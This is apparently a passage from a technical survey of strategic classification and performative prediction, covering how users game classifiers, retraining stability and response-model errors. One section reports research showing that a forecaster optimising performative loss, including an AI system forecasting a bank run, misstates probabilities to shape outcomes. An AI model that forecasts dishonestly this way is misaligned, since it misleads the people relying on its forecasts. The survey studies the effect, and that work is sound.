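The Lagrangian response may have missed many more points elsewhere. Geary and colleagues chose ε for each dataset so that about half of the points could game a linear classifier trained on the original data. That should give figures near 50% for the linear models, but the Lagrangian response finds between 0.32% and 37.64%. Part of the gap could come from how the points were counted, for instance if the target was half of the rejected points rather than half of all points. The closed form gives the exact number for a linear model, so adding a column with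 that number would show how much the search misses. Agreement also ignores where users end up and the value of the cost function there, so a method that moves everyone too far can still get a perfect result.

The choice of method matters much more in some set-ups than in others. In the 2025 paper, on the Give Me Some Credit data, the gradient response gamed 60.76% of points against an ordinary network and the Lagrangian response gamed 61.16%. Against a network built to have a convex score, the figures were 26.60% and 79.80%. This second network was 63% accurate on unaltered data, 68% against gradient-response users and 50% against Lagrangian users. A learner who tested it only with the gradient response would have concluded that gaming did not reduce its accuracy.

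### Differentiating the response

Training through these responses requires knowing how x' changes with θ. Differentiating every step of a long search would take a lot of computation. The implicit function theorem avoids this by using only the equations that hold at the end of the search, as with the smoothed layer's derivatives. *On the Differentiability of the Solution to Convex Optimization Problems* (Barratt, 2018) derives the general method for convex problems, and Geary and colleagues apply it to the strategic response.

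For a user who crosses with some budget to spare, μ₂ is zero and two equations hold at the solution:

∇c(x, x') = μ₁ ∇f(x'; θ)

f(x'; θ) = γ

The symbol ∇ is the gradient with respect to x'. The upper equation means that the user crosses the boundary where the cost and the score increase in the same direction. When the cost is squared distance, the user meets the boundary at a right angle. The lower equation means that the user stops at the margin.

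Both must still hold after a small change in θ, so differentiating them gives

H dx' − ∇f dμ₁ = μ₁ d(∇f)

∇f · dx' = −df

H is the matrix of second derivatives of L with respect to x'. The terms df and d(∇f) are the changes in the score and its slope that the new θ would cause if x' stayed fixed. Solving these linear equations gives dx', the change in the user's response. The full version has another row for the budget.

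With one feature and the score x' + b, raising b by 0.01 moves the boundary down by 0.01, and the equations give dx' = −0.01. The user stops 0.01 sooner, and the presented score stays at γ. The presented score stays at γ for any network, because the lower equation makes the change in x' cancel the change in the score. These users follow the boundary exactly, like the bank's applicants between 0.3 and 0.5, whereas Levanon and Rosenfeld's smoothed users at τ = 1 hardly react.

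Solving the system for every user at every training step takes time. Barratt notes that many standard solvers have already done most of this computation when they reach the solution. A gradient search produces no comparable results to reuse, so Geary and colleagues approximate the inverse of the matrix by summing the results of a limited number of repeated multiplications. They also allow only a few search steps during training. This introduces another error when the search stops early, because the equations are exact only at a true solution.

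The method fails when the matrix is singular, meaning that the equations don't determine a unique dx'. This happens for a user at the exact centre of a round rejected region, where moving in any direction has the same cost, and for a user whose lowest cost of crossing is exactly 2. The method also fails for a user who starts exactly at the margin. This user moves if the rule gets stricter but stays if it gets more lenient, so the derivative is different on each side.

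A training set will rarely contain anyone in exactly these positions, but users near a jump are a bigger problem. As in the bank example, their derivatives don't show that a small change in the rule would make them give up or start moving. Nor do the derivatives show that a user with two crossings of nearly equal cost may suddenly switch from one to the other. Barratt assumes a convex problem, which rules out such competing solutions. With a network, the equations describe only one crossing, so they don't show whether another now has a lower cost. Implicit differentiation therefore gives the correct slope between jumps but, unlike smoothing, does nothing about the jumps.

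The networks in the experiments use ReLU units, which turn negative inputs into zero and pass positive ones through unchanged, so the score consists of linear pieces joined at creases. The second derivatives in H do not exist at a crease. Within a single piece, the response is a projection onto a straight boundary. But where the accepted region has a corner that juts out towards rejected users, that corner is the nearest accepted point for a range of starting points. Many users can then move to a point where the formula does not apply.

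Some recent methods do not use this derivative. *Breaking the Gradient Barrier* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses large language models instead, and *When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* (2026) simulates users' changes through the input of a pretrained model, without retraining it.

### What a network can no longer express

Even if a learner could compute every response exactly, non-linear classifiers would have a limit that linear ones do not. With a linear classifier, the learner can undo the effect of gaming by moving the boundary back. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, 2025) shows that this often fails when the boundary is non-linear. The paper studies the "effective classifier", which maps each user's original features to the decision the user gets after responding. In the main case, the cost of a response is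 the distance moved, and every user can move up to a distance R. The effective classifier then accepts everyone who starts within R of the region that the published classifier accepts.

If the published classifier accepts a disc of radius 1 and R is 1, the effective classifier accepts a disc of radius 2. If it rejects only a disc of radius 3, the rejected disc shrinks to radius 2, and if it rejects only a disc of radius 0.9, everybody gets in. The general rule concerns curvature, written κ, which is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that fits the boundary best at a given point. It counts as positive where the accepted region bulges outwards and negative where the rejected region does. At points where the boundary shifts smoothly, the effective curvature is

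κ / (1 + Rκ)

Outward bulges of the accepted region become gentler and cannot have curvature above 1/R, while bulges of the rejected region become sharper. Stretches of the published boundary where κ is below −1/R have no effect, because users can reach the accepted region elsewhere by moving a shorter distance. Gaming smooths the boundary in only one direction, contrary to what Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld had expected. Corners of the accepted region become rounded, but new kinks can appear in the effective boundary where the published one was smooth.

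Some effective classifiers are therefore impossible. Suppose a learner wants to accept users who start inside a ball of radius 0.9R and nobody else. To let in the user at the centre, the published classifier has to accept some point within R of that user. But everyone within R of that point can also reach it, and they fill a ball of radius R, which is too large to fit inside the intended one. Narrow accepted strips and accepted regions with sharp outward corners are impossible for similar reasons. Neural networks are universal approximators, so a large enough network can approximate any reasonable boundary arbitrarily closely. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld conclude that neural networks, like every other universal class of models, lose this property once users respond.

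This limits accuracy regardless of training or capacity. For example, suppose users lie along a line, and each qualified user has an unqualified neighbour a tiny distance away on either side. A flexible enough classifier could separate them perfectly if nobody gamed it. But when users do, at least one of the two neighbours can follow a qualified user anywhere, so the learner gains nothing by accepting anyone. It does best by rejecting everybody, which is right two thirds of the time. If qualified and unqualified users instead alternate at whole numbers along the line, accuracy cannot exceed 0.5 + 1/⌊2R + 1⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. This limit is 59% for R = 5.

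These examples are designed to be difficult. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld also calculated the ceiling for synthetic data drawn from two overlapping bell curves. The ceiling fell as the groups overlapped more and as users could move farther, but when the overlap was large, the best non-linear classifier still did much better than the best linear one. They suggest that users' movements could also help, by removing some of the fine detail that a network might otherwise overfit.

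Gaming can change how hard a class of classifiers is to learn. The usual measure of this difficulty is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. A class is learnable from a finite sample, in the standard theoretical sense, only if its VC dimension is finite. Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld construct a class whose VC dimension drops from infinity to zero under gaming. Its classifiers differ only in which tiny holes they cut out of the accepted region, and users can move out of any of these holes. But the VC dimension cannot fall if it was finite and rescaling the inputs of any classifier in the class gives another classifier in the class, as is true for most types of neural network. The VC dimension can also rise. In a test with random polynomial classifiers, approximating the effective boundary often took a polynomial of higher degree than the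 original one.

Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld found no learnable class that gaming made unlearnable, and conjectured that none exists when the cost is a standard measure of distance. Filmus, Moran, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2026) have since constructed one in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability*. In a simple version, each set S of whole numbers from 1 to n has one classifier, which accepts a single point just above each number in S, shifted by a tiny amount unique to S. No two of these classifiers accept the same point, so the VC dimension is 1. If users can move by up to 1/3, a user at 2⅓ can reach an accepted point exactly when 2 is in S, whatever the shift. The users at 1⅓, 2⅓ and so on up to n⅓ can therefore receive any combination of decisions, so the VC dimension becomes at least n. A more elaborate version makes it infinite, and the class is then unlearnable.

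The counterexample depends on a class that nobody would use in practice. Filmus and colleagues prove that a class stays learnable if its classifiers and the moves open to each user can all be described with arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials and logarithms. Neural networks with common activation functions meet this condition, as do most of the usual cost functions. The theorem does not show how to find the best network, and it covers only whether users can reach an accepted point, not which reachable point they choose.

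## The two parts of the gradient, and what each rewards

A classifier's parameters θ affect a user's loss both through the score and through the features that the user presents. The chain rule separates the two effects. If Δ stands for the presented features, the derivative of one user's loss is

dℓ/dθ = ∂ℓ/∂θ + (∂ℓ/∂Δ)(∂Δ/∂θ)

The part before the plus sign is the direct gradient. It treats the presented features as fixed data, as ordinary training does, so following it fits the classifier to the data it currently receives. The part after the plus sign is the indirect gradient, which multiplies the change in the user's features by the effect of that change on the loss. Following it changes the data so that the classifier has a lower loss on them.

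The same split works when people's outcomes change as well as their features. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, write the gradient of the performative risk as

∇PR(θ) = E[ ∇ℓ(θ; z) ] + E[ ℓ(θ; z) ∇log p_θ(z) ]

where p_θ(z) is the probability of case z once the learner has deployed θ. Descending along the right-hand term makes cases with a high loss rarer and cases with a low loss more common.

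The direct gradient and the full gradient can point in opposite directions. In one example from Miller and colleagues, a model predicts a single number, and the average outcome is a multiple of that number. Suppose the multiple is 2 and the model predicts 1. The average outcome is then 2, so training on the direct gradient raises the prediction. But raising the prediction to 2 raises the average outcome to 4, which doubles the gap between them. Training on the full gradient instead lowers the prediction to 0, where it equals the average outcome.

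### A coin whose odds depend on the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. With one choice of their constants, a forecaster who announces probability q for heads changes the actual probability of heads to 0.5 + 0.3q. The loss is the squared difference between q and the outcome, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails.

An honest forecast has to equal the probability it brings about, so q = 0.5 + 0.3q, which gives q ≈ 0.714. This is the stable point, because no other forecast has a lower loss while the coin lands heads 71.4% of the time. A forecaster who starts at 0.5 and keeps updating to the latest observed frequency announces 0.65, then 0.695, then 0.709, and soon settles at 0.714.

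The performative optimum is instead q = 0.875, which minimizes the average loss over heads and tails, 0.5 − 0.7q + 0.4q². With that forecast, the coin lands heads 76.25% of the time, so the forecast is about 11 percentage points too high, but its loss is lower than the honest forecast's.

*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues, 2025) explains this by splitting the expected squared loss into the forecast's error, (q − p)², and the outcome's uncertainty, p(1 − p), where q is the forecast and p is the actual probability.

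| Forecast | Actual probability | Forecast error | Outcome uncertainty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.714 | 0.714 | 0 | 0.204 | 0.204 |
| 0.875 | 0.7625 | 0.013 | 0.181 | 0.194 |

In ordinary forecasting, the forecaster cannot change p, so only the error matters. Here the forecaster can also reduce the loss by misstating the probability slightly to make the coin more predictable. The direct gradient, 2(q − p), is zero at the honest forecast, where q = p. The indirect gradient, 0.3(1 − 2q), is −0.129 there, so a higher forecast would reduce the loss. At q = 0.875, the two gradients are 0.225 and −0.225 and cancel.

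The misstatement grows with the forecaster's influence. If the honest forecast stays at 0.714 but the influence rises from 0.3 to about 0.36, the best forecast is 100%, although the coin lands heads only 82% of the time. Tsoy and colleagues show that once the influence reaches 0.5, the best forecast is always 0% or 100%, unless the coin would otherwise be fair. Influence can also be negative, meaning that a forecast makes its outcome less likely, as when a forecast of clear roads attracts drivers. The best forecast is then closer to even odds than the honest one. With an influence of −0.3 and the same honest forecast, the best forecast is 67%, and the actual probability is 73%.

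Changing the loss function does not generally solve this. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) study all scores that reward honesty when forecasts have no influence, including squared loss. They prove that for randomly chosen smooth influences, the optimal forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. For two outcomes, a specially designed score can bring the optimal forecast as close to honesty as desired, but the stakes must then vary enormously from one probability to another. For three or more outcomes, no score can do this. In 948 simulations with five outcomes and random linear influences, the distance between the optimal forecast and the true distribution averaged 0.10. They also find that retraining avoids the problem under suitable conditions,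 because it chooses each forecast while holding the outcome's probability fixed.

But an honest forecast can still do harm. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose readers consult an AI system's forecast of the probability of a bank run before deciding whether to withdraw their money. With their formula for the readers' reaction, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all honest. Retraining leads to 10% from any starting forecast below 60%, and to 90% from any above it. The 10% and 90% forecasts both have a squared loss of 0.09, so the loss gives no reason to prefer the one that spares the bank. The performative optimum is to forecast a run with certainty, which makes the actual probability 94.6% and lowers the loss to 0.054.

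### When retraining settles down

Ignoring the indirect gradient amounts to retraining on data that already reflect people's responses. Perdomo and colleagues study two versions of this. In repeated risk minimisation, the learner deploys a model, collects the resulting data, fully fits a new model to them, and repeats. In repeated gradient descent, the learner takes only one direct gradient step between deployments. A learner with a response model can simulate either procedure by recalculating people's responses to each new model.

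With a convex loss, both procedures settle only at stable points. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a stable point as a Nash equilibrium, in which each side's choice is best given the other's. The performative optimum is instead the outcome of the Stackelberg game.

Perdomo and colleagues' main theorem gives a condition under which retraining converges. It uses three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data shift when the parameters move by one unit, with the shift measured as the average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness β limits how much the gradient of the loss changes when a data point or the parameters move by one unit. The strong convexity γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the parameters change. If

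ε < γ/β

there is exactly one stable point, and each round of retraining multiplies the distance to it by at most εβ/γ.

Changing the parameters by one unit shifts the data by at most ε, which changes the gradient by at most εβ. If the loss has curvature γ, its minimum then moves by at most εβ/γ. When this ratio is below 1, each correction is smaller than the one before. For the coin, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.3, so each update removes 70% of the remaining gap. Repeated gradient descent also converges, under a somewhat stricter condition and with a small enough step.

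The theorem needs all of its conditions. Suppose the loss is the outcome times θ, where θ lies between −1 and 1, and the outcome equals εθ. This loss has no curvature, and unless retraining starts at exactly 0, it ends up alternating between −1 and 1, however small ε is. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 if the forecast is at least 0.5 and 1 otherwise. There is no stable forecast, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1.

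*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also gives an example where a discontinuous distribution map leaves no stable point. A learner can get around this by choosing at random among several models. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives a method for finding such stable mixtures for convex losses under any distribution map. In the example with no stable forecast, the learner could toss a fair coin to choose between 0.5 and a forecast just below it. The outcome would then be 1 half the time, and no single forecast could do noticeably better on those data.

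The sensitivity condition can hold even when some users jump. In the loan example, raising the threshold by 0.01 makes a fifth of applicants move 0.01 further and one in a hundred drop back by 0.2. The average change is 0.004, so ε is at most 0.4. The example instead fails the convexity condition, because the error rate is not a convex function of the threshold.

In general, efficient methods can't go far beyond the theorem's limit. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that when εβ/γ is only slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable point can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary game, for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. This holds even for a quadratic loss and linear shifts in the data. It is a worst-case result, and the question is still open for ordinary strategic classification, which they suspect may be easier. A learner can force the ratio below 1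 by adding a large penalty on the parameters, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may remove the stable points worth finding.

### How bad a stable point can be

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that every stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of every performative optimum, where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. The bound suggests that retraining is good enough when people react weakly, but Miller and colleagues show that it can be too loose to be informative.

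In their example, every data point z equals εθ and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². With β = γ = 1 and ε = 0.75, the retraining theorem applies, and each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ converges to the stable point at 0. But the performative risk is −0.25θ², so 0 is the worst possible choice. If θ can range from −10 to 10, the risk is 0 at the stable point and −25 at either end. The bound only places the optimum within 15 of the stable point, which covers the entire range. Descending the direct gradient, 0.25θ, moves θ towards 0, while descending the indirect gradient, −0.75θ, which is three times as large, moves it away.

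In another of their examples, every model is a stable point. Outcomes average exactly what the model predicts, and their spread is proportional to the prediction. The direct gradient is therefore zero everywhere, and retraining never changes the model. The optimum is to predict zero, because outcomes then have no spread. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data collected there never contradict the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues add that a learner can check whether a model is stable using only that model's data, but checking whether it is optimal requires comparing every possible model on the data it would produce.

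Following the full gradient reliably leads to the optimum when the performative risk is convex. Miller and colleagues prove that it is convex if ε is at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining, and the distribution map meets one more condition. When two models' parameters are averaged, any fixed model must do at least as well on the data the averaged model produces as on a mixture of the two models' data with the same weights. This condition holds, for example, when the loss is convex in the data and the parameters shift everyone's data linearly. The risk can also be convex however strongly people react, as when a model forecasts an election margin under squared loss and its parameters shift the margin linearly.

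*Optimizing the Performative Risk under Weak Convexity Assumptions* (Zhao, 2022) replaces strong convexity with weaker conditions that concern only the data produced by the optimum. But its main theorems also assume that the optimum is a stable point, which isn't true even of the coin.

Miller and colleagues also compared the two approaches on the credit simulator from *Performative Prediction*, in which users shift their features by ε times the classifier's weights. They tested one method that fits a model of the response and another that estimates the full gradient from trial deployments. With ε at 0.0001, both reached clearly higher accuracy than two forms of retraining. Miller and colleagues take this as evidence that stable points perform worse, but at that setting users barely move unless the weights are very large. Some of the gap may therefore reflect how quickly the methods learn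 rather than the solutions they eventually reach. With ε at 100, the method with a response model lost only a little accuracy, retraining soon stopped improving, and the trial-deployment method failed despite extensive tuning.

### The loan example again

In the loan example, applicants with scores above 0.5 will repay, anyone can profitably raise their score by up to 0.2, and the best threshold is 0.7. Suppose the bank starts at 0.5 and retrains by choosing the threshold that makes the fewest errors on the latest data.

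When the threshold is 0.5, a fifth of all applicants present a score of exactly 0.5, and none of them will repay. Everyone with a higher score will, so the best threshold on these data is just above 0.5. Once the bank adopts it, applicants move up to the new threshold and the bank has to raise it again. With each small increase, the group at the threshold contains more people who will repay, because everyone who started between t − 0.2 and t moves up to a threshold of t. At 0.6, half of the group will repay, so rejecting the group no longer reduces errors. The bank stops there, with an error rate of 10%.

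Every threshold t from 0.6 to 0.7 is stable. Everyone who presents a score above t will repay, nobody below it will, and at least half of the people exactly at t will, so no other threshold makes fewer errors on those data. Some make equally few, because nobody presents a score between t − 0.2 and t, and any threshold in that gap leads to the same decisions. Retraining therefore leaves the threshold unchanged only if the bank keeps its current one when there is a tie. If the bank chose the middle of the gap instead, a threshold of 0.65 would drop to 0.55 and start rising again.

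Thresholds above 0.7 are not stable, because some people who will repay can't reach them. Those people present their original scores, and the bank can see from the data that it should lower the threshold to 0.5. The threshold would then start rising again.

Only 0.7 is optimal. The error rate falls steadily from 10% at 0.6 to zero at 0.7, but the data collected at 0.6 don't show this. Raising the threshold from 0.60 to 0.61 helps purely through an indirect effect, in which 1% of applicants, none of whom will repay, decide that moving is no longer worthwhile.

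### Nine datasets

Geary and colleagues tested whether the indirect gradient improves neural networks by training the same type of network in four ways. The first did not account for gaming. The second and third used only the direct gradient but simulated users differently. The second used the gradient response, which raises a user's score by gradient ascent, and the third used the Lagrangian response, which searches for the crossing of the decision boundary that takes the least effort. The fourth used the full gradient with the Lagrangian response.

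The full gradient did clearly better on a small artificial dataset with qualified users in a disc and unqualified users in a half-ring around one side of it. After training with the direct gradient alone, most unqualified users could still get accepted. The full gradient moved the boundary farther from them.

The table shows percentage accuracy on real datasets after simulated test users responded. A test user counted as gaming the network if either response method found a worthwhile way for them to be accepted.

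| Dataset | Ignores gaming | Direct, gradient response | Direct, Lagrangian response | Full, Lagrangian response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank customer churn | 80.75 | 67.55 | 81.30 | 85.50 |
| Credit card default | 81.55 | 81.32 | 82.23 | 82.53 |
| Employee | 74.87 | 76.58 | 76.80 | 76.91 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 61.20 | 56.42 | 60.81 | 64.19 |
| Houses | 93.31 | 93.19 | 95.13 | 96.00 |
| HR analytics | 78.84 | 80.25 | 78.71 | 78.21 |
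| Mobile c36 | 62.18 | 63.60 | 85.96 | 64.46 |
| Statlog | 71.00 | 68.00 | 69.50 | 71.00 |
| Water quality | 60.11 | 57.56 | 58.29 | 62.30 |

The full gradient has the highest accuracy on six datasets, ties with ignoring gaming on Statlog, and loses on HR analytics and mobile c36. Of its six wins, only those on bank customer churn, Give Me Some Credit and Houses have 95% intervals that don't overlap with the runner-up's. The intervals don't overlap for either loss. They also reflect only the number of test cases, not how much results vary between training runs. Geary and colleagues' claim that the full gradient "consistently" achieves higher accuracy is too strong for these results.

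The last two columns are the cleanest test of the indirect gradient because they use the same response model. Adding the indirect gradient raises accuracy on seven of the nine datasets, usually by less than five points, but lowers it by 21.5 points on mobile c36. That drop alone makes average accuracy slightly lower with the indirect gradient (75.7%) than without it (76.5%).

The choice of response model matters at least as much as the indirect gradient. On bank customer churn, training against the gradient response is 13 points less accurate than ignoring gaming. Switching to the Lagrangian response recovers this loss, and including the indirect gradient then adds four points.

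### Why the full gradient can lose

By definition, no stable point has a lower performative risk than the performative optimum. If training with the full gradient does much worse than a stable point, as on mobile c36, the search must have missed the optimum or minimised a quantity that differs from the error on test users.

Training can easily miss the optimum because the performative risk can have many local minima. Perdomo and colleagues show that it can curve downwards everywhere even when the loss itself is strongly convex and retraining converges. A neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights, so Miller and colleagues' guarantees don't apply. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that even finding a local optimum can be intractable in a version of strategic classification where the learner changes one decision at a time. On mobile c36, the network trained with the full gradient was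 only about two points more accurate than the one trained without accounting for gaming. This would fit training that got stuck before it found a good defence.

Approximation errors are another likely cause. The direct gradient needs only the features the user presents, but the indirect gradient also needs the derivative of the response, which Geary and colleagues' shortened searches only approximate. An error in that derivative can turn a step in the wrong direction.

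A simulated user who games the network always presents a score exactly at the margin, and the loss depends on the presented features only through that score. The direct and indirect gradients for this user therefore cancel exactly. Even if Geary and colleagues had enough computing power to calculate the full gradient perfectly, users who cross the boundary would contribute nothing to it, and the network would learn only from those who don't change their features.

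Individual applicants' gradients also leave out those who would give up if the rule became slightly stricter. This is why a gradient step with logistic loss lowers the bank's threshold from 0.5. Summed over all applicants, the individual full gradients come to 0.095. The direct gradient alone is −0.005, so a step that uses only this part raises the threshold very slightly. Dropping the indirect gradient gives the right direction here because the applicants at the threshold still count. Including those who would give up adds −0.095 to the sum of the individual full gradients. The full gradient is then zero at 0.5 and negative just above it, where gradient steps raise the threshold as they should.

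The network's gains on six datasets are therefore unlikely to come from predicting who will give up. They may come from reducing the influence of users at the boundary, or from the approximations, which prevent the two gradients from cancelling completely. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

A learner can account for the users who give up by measuring how the average loss over the population changes with the parameters, instead of differentiating each user's loss separately. *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise* (2025) does this for users who see a slightly distorted version of the classifier. Each user's response still jumps, but different distortions make it jump at different parameter values, so the average loss changes smoothly. The learner can then estimate the slope from loss values alone, although some such estimators are very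 noisy.

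## Where the response model comes from, and what happens when it is wrong

A response model depends on assumptions about how much it costs users to change their features and how much they value acceptance. In the loan example, where applicants can profitably raise their scores by 0.2, the bank's error rate equals the amount by which it misestimates that distance. The bank turns away people who would have repaid if its estimate is too high, and lends to people who won't repay if it is too low.

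How close a learner can get depends on what it can find out about the true response. Kehrenberg and colleagues classify response mechanisms by this access. A learner that can't observe any responses beforehand has to assume a cost function. One that can deploy several classifiers may instead fit a cost function to the results, estimate the indirect gradient from them, or search for a good classifier without a response model.

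### Guarding against a range of costs

*One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs* deals with learners who get only one attempt. Trying several rules may be impossible in financial regulation, for example, and unethical in school testing. The paper proves that any error in the cost these learners assume can be disastrous. Given two cost functions that assign even slightly different costs to changing the features, there is a population that a linear classifier can classify perfectly under either cost, but a classifier that is perfect under one is wrong half the time under the other.

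A version with one feature shows how this happens. Suppose users can move by 1 under the first cost and by 1.1 under the second. They all start within 0.05 of 0, and the half who start above 0 are qualified, while the half who start below are not. A threshold of 1 classifies everyone correctly under the first cost but accepts everyone under the second. A threshold of 1.1 classifies everyone correctly under the second cost but rejects everyone under the first.

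This population is artificial, because every user starts in the narrow band where the two costs disagree about who gets in. The paper also analyses a more natural case, in which qualified and unqualified users form two round, bell-shaped clouds. Let m be the distance from each cloud's centre to the midpoint between them, s the spread of each cloud, and e the learner's error about how far users can move towards the boundary. The wrong cost then raises the error rate by

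Φ(m/s) − ½ [ Φ((m − e)/s) + Φ((m + e)/s) ]

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. If m is twice s, the best classifier is right 97.7% of the time. Misjudging the distance by half of s costs only 1.4 points of accuracy, while misjudging it by twice s costs about 23.

A small error in the estimated cost can still produce a large error in the predicted change when a feature is easy to change. Suppose acceptance is worth 1 and changing a feature costs 0.1 per unit, so users can change it by up to 10 units. A learner who estimates the unit cost at 0.12 expects them to change it by at most 8.3. If the unit cost is 1, the same error of 0.02 lowers that limit only from 1 to 0.98. The learner therefore needs the most precise cost estimates for the features that users can change most easily.

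Overestimating how far users can move is also risky. Some qualified users start on the wrong side of the boundary and are accepted only if they move, so an overly strict rule rejects them. If the bank knows only that applicants can move by between 0.1 and 0.3, it could prepare for the largest distance by setting a threshold of 0.8. That threshold has an error rate of 20% if the true distance is 0.1, while a threshold of 0.7 has an error rate of at most 10% across the whole range.

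Min-max training generalises this compromise. The learner chooses a set of plausible costs and looks for the classifier with the lowest loss under the worst cost in the set. With the strategic hinge loss, a cost affects the loss only through the maximum amount by which users can raise their score. The average loss is piecewise linear in that amount, so the learner can find the worst cost by checking the points where the pieces meet and the two ends of the range. It then takes a gradient step to reduce the loss under that cost, finds the new worst cost, and repeats.

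A suitable penalty on the dual norm of the weights makes the loss convex, and the paper proves that the procedure then approaches the best worst-case loss at a rate of 1/√T after T steps. One penalty coefficient works for every cost in the set, so choosing it doesn't require knowing the true cost. But the guarantee applies only if the true cost is in the set, and widening the set reduces accuracy because the learner has to guard against costs that nobody may have.

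Levanon and Rosenfeld tested min-max training with their smoothed layer on two synthetic clusters of users. The learner's estimate of the manipulation cost was four times the true value. Under the original best-response formula, the learner would have expected users to move by at most 1 when they could move by 2. Training on the wrong cost gave 74% accuracy, min-max training gave 91%, and training on the true cost gave about 100%.

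The range of costs in this experiment corresponds to users who can move distances from about 0.7 to 2.6. A compromise between those extremes is near 1.7, much closer to the true distance than the learner's estimate was. This probably explains most of the improvement. The range also included the true cost, but a real learner could not have checked that it did.

### When a wrong model is worse than none

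In the loan example, ignoring how applicants respond gives an error rate of 20%. Any underestimate of how far they can move gives a lower error rate, because it still shifts the threshold in the right direction. An overestimate helps only if it is less than twice the true distance. Above that, the error rate is higher than if the bank had ignored the response.

A response model can also be wrong about which changes are possible. Levanon and Rosenfeld tested this with two features related by the curve x₂ = −x₁², with x₁ spread evenly between −5 and 5. Users with a positive x₁ were qualified, and all users could move only along that curve. A classifier trained without accounting for gaming was 89% accurate. One trained with a response model that let users move in any direction was only 52% accurate, hardly better than guessing.

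The squared distance from the point (−1, −1) to the origin is 2, which is exactly the value of acceptance. About a tenth of users are therefore unqualified but close enough to cross a boundary at x₁ = 0, which explains the 89%.

The 52% is harder to explain. Levanon and Rosenfeld attribute it to the false assumption of free movement, which led the learner to put all the weight on x₁. But if users follow the original best-response formula, a learner that made only that mistake would set the threshold at about 1.41. Users on the curve could reach it from about 0.84, so the classifier would wrongly reject only about 8% of them. The rest of the loss presumably comes from the smoothing or from how training went. The experiment shows that a wrong response model can be worse than none, but the size of the gap may differ for other methods.

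To fix this, Levanon and Rosenfeld learned the constraint from data. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and reconstructs them, to find the directions in which the data vary. They then allowed each simulated user to move only along the tangent to the curve at the user's starting point. This raised accuracy to 98%. The method requires no data on how users respond, only the assumption that users who change their features will still look like some existing user.

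Similarly, once squared distance made up enough of the true cost in the spam experiment, the algorithm that assumed a linear cost did worse than one that ignored gaming.

### Fitting the model to observed responses

A learner who can deploy more than one classifier doesn't have to guess. Lin and Zrnic (2024), in *Plug-in Performative Optimization*, study a procedure with three steps:

1. Deploy classifiers with randomly chosen parameters, and record each classifier together with the data it produces.
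2. Choose a family of response models with a few unknown parameters, and fit those parameters to the records.
3. Compute the classifier that would be best if the fitted response model were true.

The last step uses no new data, because the learner can simulate the fitted response to any classifier.

For a threshold rule, the unknown parameter can be how far users can move, and the learner can estimate it from the share of users who end up exactly at the threshold. When the bank's threshold is 0.5, a fifth of applicants present a score of exactly 0.5. All applicants' original scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the bank can infer that everyone who started up to 0.2 below the threshold moved up to it. Lin and Zrnic bound the error of this kind of estimate. In the loan example, the bound is about 0.04 with 95% confidence after 1,000 applicants, and about 0.014 after 10,000.

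The family of response models may not contain the true one. Lin and Zrnic split the resulting risk into two parts. The misspecification error is the largest gap, over all classifiers, between the true performative risk and the risk predicted by the best-fitting response model with unlimited data. The statistical error is the largest gap between that prediction and the prediction of the model fitted to n observations. Their bound is

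excess risk ≤ 2 × (misspecification error + statistical error)

where the excess risk is how much worse the chosen classifier is than the performative optimum. The factor of 2 arises because the fitted model can be wrong in two places. It may make the chosen classifier look better than it is, and it may make the true optimum look worse than it is.

For example, suppose a tenth of users behave arbitrarily and the fitted model describes everyone else correctly. Then the predicted error rate for any classifier is off by at most 10 percentage points. With enough data, the chosen classifier's error rate is at most 20 points above the lowest possible one.

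The actual excess risk can be far below the bound. Lin and Zrnic illustrate their method with a coin whose odds depend on the forecast in a curved way, while the learner fits a straight line. If a forecast of q makes the probability of heads 0.5 + 0.2q + 0.1q², the best-fitting line is 0.5 + 0.275q. This line leads the learner to forecast 0.81, while the true optimum is 1. The learner's squared loss is 0.205, compared with 0.200 at the optimum and 0.216 for the honest forecast that retraining would reach. Even with the wrong model, the learner therefore achieves about two thirds of the possible improvement over retraining, and its excess risk of 0.005 is a tenth of what the bound allows.

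### Why a wrong model can beat a search without one

The learner could avoid misspecification by deploying a classifier, measuring its loss, and trying another. Lin and Zrnic compare their method with a bandit algorithm, which does this while balancing tests of new options against use of those that have worked. With d parameters, the bandit algorithm's excess risk shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+1)), whereas the fitted model's statistical error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/2). For a classifier with nine parameters, halving the bandit algorithm's excess risk takes about 1,000 times as many observations, while halving the fitted model's statistical error takes about four times as many.

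A search without a response model gives little information about classifiers far from those it has tried. A response model with a few parameters applies to every classifier, so data collected under one help predict how people would respond to the others. If the model is wrong, more data can't remove the resulting error, so with enough trials the search must eventually find a better classifier than the model does. But each trial means using a classifier to decide real people's loans or school places, and few institutions could run enough of them.

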